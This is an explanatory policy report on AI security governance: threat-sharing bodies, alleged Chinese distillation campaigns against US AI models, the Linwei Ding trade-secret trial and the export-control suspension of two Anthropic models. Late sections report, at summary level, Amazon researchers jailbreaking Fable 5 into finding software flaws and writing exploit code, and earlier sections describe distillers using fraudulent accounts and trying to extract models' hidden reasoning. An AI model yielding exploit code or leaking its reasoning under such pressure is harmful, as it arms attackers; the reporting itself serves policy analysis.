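Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, belongs to an ISAC, and Alder's engineers notice someone trying stolen passwords from a group of internet addresses. They send the addresses to the ISAC, whose analysts remove Alder's name, compare the report with others and circulate a warning. If a second member finds the same addresses in its own records, it can report the match, also anonymously. Members want anonymity because some compete with each other and don't want a rival's salespeople to hear about their break-ins.

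Reports usually carry a mark from the Traffic Light Protocol, an international convention on who may see shared information. A RED report is only for its direct recipients, such as the people at a meeting. Recipients of an AMBER report can share it within their own organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. GREEN reports can go to the wider security community, and CLEAR reports can go to anybody. The convention has no legal force of its own, but a member who leaks reports will probably stop receiving them.

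On 10 September 2026, water utilities received WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice marked CLEAR that summarises a federal advisory about the copying of American AI models. In a note, an analyst adds that the subject lies outside a utility's usual concerns, but that a utility choosing an AI supplier could ask how the supplier detects abuse of accounts. WaterISAC shared the advisory "for situational awareness", attributed the accusations to the agencies, and did not assess whether they were true or whether the copying endangered the country.

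ISACs also exchange information with the government and, through a national council, with each other. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* says that trusted procedures already exist for passing sensitive intelligence in both directions. But an ISAC has no authority to decide whether an incident is a national security matter. Its analysts may call a threat serious, and members may act on that assessment, but the ISAC cannot open a criminal investigation or restrict an export.

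### Legal protection, due to expire

A company's lawyers may worry that sharing information will lead to lawsuits over customers' data or cooperation with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses much of this worry. It lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and defences against it, with each other and the federal government. It also protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains.

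The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says a long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

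The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls the legal roadblocks to sharing threat information "a myth", because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long held that properly designed exchanges do not violate antitrust law. It faults government-run exchanges for failing to deliver anything useful in time. The agencies' position is a good answer on antitrust, but it does not cover privacy lawsuits from customers.

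Companies also lost a protected place to talk to officials when the Trump administration closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in early 2025. The council had let the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies confer with the owners of water, power and telecommunications systems, according to CyberScoop. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security established a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), so they make no determinations either.

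The old council gave participants liability protections, which allowed executives to discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory risk. ANCHOR-CI's founding notice omits these protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* summarises the complaint of its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, that the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from talking.

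### Where AI developers can share

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with the reports. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed through two exercises that Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. Because reporting is voluntary, the playbook would not have prevented OpenAI's executives from keeping quiet about the 2023 breach.

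The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said he did not want the center to duplicate what companies already had.

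By early December there was still no public sign of a launch. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse exists, but it handles software flaws that AI finds, not attacks on AI developers. The White House's AI task force, which does not include CISA, has been discussing standards for how developers report incidents and share security information. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said CISA's absence could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure companies.

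IT-ISAC, the technology sector's information-sharing centre, doubts that AI needs a new body. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that other tools, such as phishing, have no ISAC of their own. It already runs forums on AI threats, and the government could already send it intelligence. This argument is persuasive for attacks made with AI, which can hit a hospital as easily as a software company, but less so for attacks on AI developers. A developer that suspects someone of copying its model through thousands of small requests needs to talk to the few other companies with the same problem, which most technology companies don't have.

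Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, developers used the forum in 2026 to coordinate against unauthorised distillation. The commentary describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

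### Anthropic's evidence against three developers

Companies had the first evidence of distillation, or training one model on another's answers, and the US government later adopted their findings as its position. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Google later documented attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

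Anthropic released the most detailed public account of model copying, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills it sought | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Account data led to specific researchers |
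| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Account data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating several tools | Technical traces, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about one percent of the exchanges. Across all three campaigns, each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach without copying anything. Individual requests also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns were recognizable because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request.

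Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

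OpenAI's executives could say very little about who had broken into the company's forum in 2023. Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns with "high confidence". It had better evidence because copying a model through a public service requires repeated access and leaves a record of millions of requests. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their own services.

Anthropic also made the national security claim. It warned that copied models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that foreign laboratories could feed the copied skills into military and intelligence systems. Its evidence for this was much weaker. Anthropic could tell from its records who had used Claude, but not what a Chinese laboratory later passed to the army, and it gave no example. It also had an interest in the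 conclusion, since it competes with these developers and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three accused developers had replied publicly by the time TechInformed covered the accusation.

### How the government took up the accusation

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo about distillation. He accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and of tricking models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House now backed the national security claim. Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" such campaigns, but outsiders could not tell from the memo how much of it came from intelligence agencies and how much from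 companies. Anthropic had said in February that it was giving technical details to the authorities.

The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A State Department cable then warned other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies.

The memo also promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. Lawfare found the promises weak and compared them to the ineffective measures the government had used against Chinese theft of intellectual property for 20 years. Sharing information was unlikely to deter anyone, but it could help a developer recognise a copying campaign that had already targeted a competitor.

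In July the government accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, saying that only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outperformed it overall. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026), he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. He added that Moonshot had trained on advanced Nvidia chips, probably obtained in Thailand.

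Anthropic could not have learned about the chips from its own account records, so the government presumably had another source for at least that part. Kratsios did not publish the evidence. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked him and repeated the national security claim, calling covert distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" that supports adversaries' military and intelligence capabilities. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before.

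Moonshot did not respond to Nextgov/FCW. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also took the short gap between American releases and the Chinese ones that follow as a sign that the Chinese models are not copies.

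Moonshot could hardly have built a model as large as K3 from Fable 5's answers, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only five weeks before K3 came out. But Moonshot could have used those answers late in training to sharpen particular skills in a model it had mostly built by itself. Developers often add another model's answers at that stage, and MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its copying to a new model.

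### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint public advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. The advisory named the three companies that Anthropic had named in February and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba earlier in the year.

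The advisory goes well beyond Anthropic's account, which covered only Claude. It says that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. It is more cautious about Beijing's role, saying that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which would not mean that it ordered them.

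For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models copied and the skills taken, but don't explain how they know. They say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later published new versions of V3, so the agencies may only have been careless about names and dates. Still, an accused company would be entitled to ask about such discrepancies at a trial, but it gets no hearing when agencies issue an advisory.

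The advisory is the closest thing in this case to a government finding that the copying was a national security matter. It does not cite PPD-41's test of likely harm or assign a level on the severity scale. Its summary says the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership", a broader and more commercial concern than the military uses Anthropic had warned about. The agencies issued it more than six months after Anthropic's post and, by their own dating, nearly two years after the copying began.

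Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory on behalf of companies that had said little themselves. The foreign ministry dismissed it as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique and common practice. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

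### Theft, a breach of terms or competition

Everyone in the dispute agrees that distillation can be legitimate. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it is not "inherently nefarious", and the advisory also acknowledges that it can be legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash series, and academics commonly distil companies' models for research. The objection must therefore rest on something other than distillation itself, such as the secrecy, the false accounts, the scale or the copier's nationality.

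Anthropic and the White House call this copying theft. The Economic Espionage Act covers trade secrets obtained by deception, and opening accounts under false names is deceptive. But a prosecutor would have to identify the secret. Claude's answers are what Anthropic sells, and trade secret law generally allows people to study a product they have bought and work out how it functions. The best candidate for a trade secret is probably the model's private reasoning, which developers often withhold or summarise. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct it. Copyright would not help much, because US law does not protect works without a human author.

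A breach of terms of service is easier to show. The companies ban the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic also bans customers in China. If Anthropic's account is right, the three developers broke these rules thousands of times. But a breach of contract is normally a private matter between the parties, and a company writes its own terms. If breaking those terms were enough to make an incident a national security matter, the company would be deciding what the state has to protect.

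China says such copying is ordinary competition and that the United States applies a double standard. This position has some merit. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based a product on a Moonshot model, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Thinking Machines, another American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say they trained on copyrighted work without permission.

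But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, so an American company doesn't need a false account to learn from them. The difference is less clear in the advisory, which includes gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025, among those that Moonshot distilled. The copyright lawsuits are a fair reason to have less sympathy for the developers, but they don't affect whether a copied skill would help the Chinese military.

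Of the three descriptions, the public evidence best supports a breach of terms. Taking hidden reasoning under a false name may be theft, but no court has tested that claim on the public facts of these campaigns. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Nextgov/FCW that policymakers should strengthen protection against model theft while preserving lawful distillation. These legal distinctions do not settle the national security question, because a lawful purchase could strengthen a foreign army and a theft might give the thief nothing of military use.

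The legal description of the copying affects whether a developer can safely share information about it. Under the 2015 act, an action that solely violates consumer terms of service does not count as a cybersecurity threat. A developer that shared details of customers who had only sent too many queries might have no protection from a lawsuit. It would have a stronger claim to protection if it could show that the customers had used false identities and networks built to avoid its controls, as Anthropic said it could.

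### What the companies can see together

The advisory asks companies to correlate activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Suppose, for example, that 600 accounts each send Alder 40 requests a day about repairing software. These 24,000 daily requests are a tiny part of Alder's traffic, and each account looks like one busy programmer. Another developer sees 700 similar accounts. A cloud company that resells both models notices that all 1,300 accounts pay with the same 30 cards, but it has no reason to find the requests suspicious. If the three companies compare their records, they can see that a single customer is collecting training data.

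Such comparisons could harm honest customers. The reseller networks that Anthropic described mixed copying with unrelated requests, so some of the people behind a suspicious address may only have wanted a cheaper subscription. If several developers block the same address because of one report, those customers lose access to all of those developers' services and may never find out why. An ISAC or the Frontier Model Forum could reduce this risk by recording who made each report, what evidence they gave, and whether anyone later withdrew it.

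A developer can share an address or a pattern of requests without knowing whether the copier works for a government or whether copying is theft. Anthropic was exchanging technical details with other laboratories, cloud providers and officials by February, two months before the White House memo. In 2023, OpenAI could likewise have shared the traces its hacker left. Its executives believed the hacker was a private person, but the hacker might also have tried other developers, which could have checked their own records for the same traces.

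## The theft of Google's AI research, judged by prosecutors and a jury

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, got a hearing, unlike the six Chinese companies that three American agencies accused of copying AI models in September 2026. Prosecutors accused him of stealing files on Google's AI computing systems, knowing or intending that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions.

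### What Ding copied, and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid detection.

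The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the secrets in the charges were model weights. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

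Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in 2024 and later counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only 105 of those documents were at issue in the trial.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers, and that November he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

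Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was abroad.

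Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and FBI agents searched his home the day before. Google reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but neither indictment gives the date of that report. At most eight days passed between Google's discovery of the earlier uploads and the search. If Google had accepted Ding's signed statement and never heard about the pitch, he might well have left with the files, which he had downloaded to his own computer that month.

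### Two offences in one act

The Economic Espionage Act defines two crimes. The maximum penalties per count, shown below, are from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

| | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets | Section 1831: economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent, in any way |
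| What the thief must intend or know | Intends that economic benefit, and intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign government, body or agent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors need approval from the head of its National Security Division to charge someone with economic espionage under section 1831. The same division handles companies' requests to delay disclosing an incident to investors. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), signed only by local prosecutors, charged Ding with four counts of theft. Eleven months later, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Two lawyers from the National Security Division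 signed the new indictment.

Section 1831 therefore works as a legal test of national security. Prosecutors decide whether to apply it and must convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and judges can overrule the jury. But the test depends on what the thief intended or knew, not on how much the country lost. Suppose an engineer at Alder, the invented AI developer, sells its training code to a broker, believing the buyer is an American start-up. If the broker works for a foreign intelligence service, the engineer has committed theft but not economic espionage, even though a foreign state now has the code. An engineer who sends a foreign ministry a trade secret of little value, however, could be guilty of economic espionage.

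Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025. He ruled that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that a "benefit" can be strategic, tactical or reputational, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). But he called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself.

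### The evidence about China

The prosecution had no message or payment from a Chinese official. It relied mostly on documents from late 2023. In a presentation to investors, Ding cited Chinese government policies that encourage AI development. He applied to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". An internal memo showed that Zhisuan hoped to sell its services to government agencies and universities. The government also argued that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*.

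The defence replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Wire China reported that his lawyers described them as personal notes on his work, and that the prosecution offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and published patents already contained some of the information. Prosecutors answered that Ding had uploaded more files when potential investors asked for technical details.

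The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January 2026 and convicted him on all 14 counts the next day.

### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that when Ding stole the secrets, he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. They told the jury that he stole them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his interest in the Chinese government dated from September 2023 onwards.

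Prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start. They also argued that he had continued the same crime by downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting those bodies. Chhabria found the first argument a "real stretch" and told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

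On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

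The ruling on timing is persuasive. The distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it is harder to defend, since a state that buys a working supercomputer presumably benefits from it. In 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted that Zhisuan's plans to serve government bodies were enough to send the charges to trial.

He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) take the case as a sign that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. That makes sense in a criminal trial, but it means a clumsy thief can avoid an espionage conviction even when the stolen files would be just as useful to a foreign state.

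On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day. He considered the recommended range of zero to six months too low, according to Rosen (2026), in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología*. Ding must also pay a fine and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. By comparison, Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme and later became an Uber executive, received 18 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

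Both sides were appealing in October. If the government wins, an appeals court could restore the jury's espionage verdict.

### Suspicion of researchers of Chinese origin

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Critics accuse the Justice Department more broadly of sweeping up innocent researchers of Chinese origin in its search for Chinese spies. Much of their criticism concerns the China Initiative, which the department ran from 2018 to 2022.

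The initiative's prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a university researcher, of defrauding NASA over research grants. A judge acquitted him after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* quotes his lawyer as saying that the FBI, under a directive to find Chinese economic espionage, had "concocted a crime". In 2015, before the initiative began, the Justice Department dropped its case against Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, after other scientists explained that the designs he had shared were not of the restricted device investigators had in mind. Neither man was charged under the Economic Espionage Act, so their cases are evidence about how investigators choose suspects rather than how juries apply section 1831.

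The Justice Department replied that it was responding to a real campaign by the Chinese state. By its own count, about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit China. But that is a share of allegations, and it would rise if prosecutors looked harder at people with ties to China. Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no decisions based on bias, but conceded that grouping the cases under that name had fed a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

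The jury and the judge both found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, so he is a poor example of an innocent researcher. Chhabria also rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. But the espionage charges against him show how the suspicion can arise. Prosecutors had no payment or message from an official, so they relied on a talent plan application and a presentation citing national policy. Many people starting a company in China would have similar documents, and engineers born there are more likely than others to start one. The judge's review gave Ding some protection, but only after he had stood convicted of economic espionage for almost seven months.

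### Strict proof, long after the theft

Half the verdict against Ding was overturned because of a problem with dates, whereas nobody had to explain the inconsistent dates in the September advisory on distillation. The trial also let the defence question whether Google had kept its files secret. But prosecutors can rely only on evidence they can use in court. If an intelligence agency knew from an intercepted call that a foreign ministry wanted the files, it might let the case fail rather than reveal the source.

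The first court ruling on whether the evidence proved espionage came more than four years after Ding's first upload. A foreign laboratory with the files could have used them for most of that time. The 2024 indictment covered specifications for versions 4 and 6 of Google's chip, and by the trial Google was already offering customers version 7.

The FBI, however, could act before the verdict because its agents needed only good reason to believe that Ding had committed a crime, and ordinary theft was enough. They seized his devices two years before a jury considered whether he had meant to help China.

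Prosecutors also depended on Google, which had the network records, recognised the files and supplied evidence of their value. A company can prevent a trial by keeping a theft secret, and the criticism of Google's security in open court may discourage other companies from reporting thefts.

### Sanctions after the acquittal

On 19 October, two months after Chhabria's ruling, the State Department separately imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the firm behind MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related Chinese entities. A spokesman called trade secret theft a serious threat to American "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests", according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

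The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first used in February. The law covers foreign companies that knowingly commit or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Officials therefore did not have to convince a jury or show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

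China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The sanctions do not contradict the acquittal, because the two laws set different tests. The test for sanctions is closer to a judgment of what the theft could do to the country, but the State Department announced its decision without publishing evidence that Zhisuan had ever used Google's files.

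## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ordered by the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department can act much faster than the courts did in Linwei Ding's case. In June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's models about a day after senior officials heard that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. The department acted because of what foreign intelligence services might do with the models, although nobody had stolen them or broken into Anthropic's computers. It used export law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical know-how.

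### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to defend software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and officials had not objected. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, another person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

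Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

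On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to give them information that could help in a cyberattack. They were on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

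Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw a threat. According to Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

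Lutnick's letter barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for every customer. This was the full withdrawal that officials had demanded that afternoon, though the letter did not order it.

### What the bypass allowed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says that Amazon's jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company's first account, on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code.

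Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with another model.

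Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the model is meant to find flaws for defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

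David Sacks, an administration adviser, said the same jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government has not published evidence for that claim.

### How one letter can require a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets licence requirements for exports in published rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It can also require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

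Lutnick's letter was much broader. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic would have to apply for a licence to do any of these or face criminal and civil penalties.

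Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because someone who learns how the technology works can take that knowledge home. If Alder, the invented AI developer, shows controlled source code to a French engineer who is in Boston on a work visa, that counts as exporting the code to France. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but many employees of AI developers are neither. Anthropic's own foreign staff therefore lost access to the models they might have had to repair.

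Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second comes from a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

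Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis to see such a risk. But the law firm found no precedent for using that ground to restrict every foreign person worldwide. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not by itself explain why the ban also covers Canadians.

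### Whether using a model is an export

Users of Fable 5 send questions to a server and receive answers, while the model weights stay on the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

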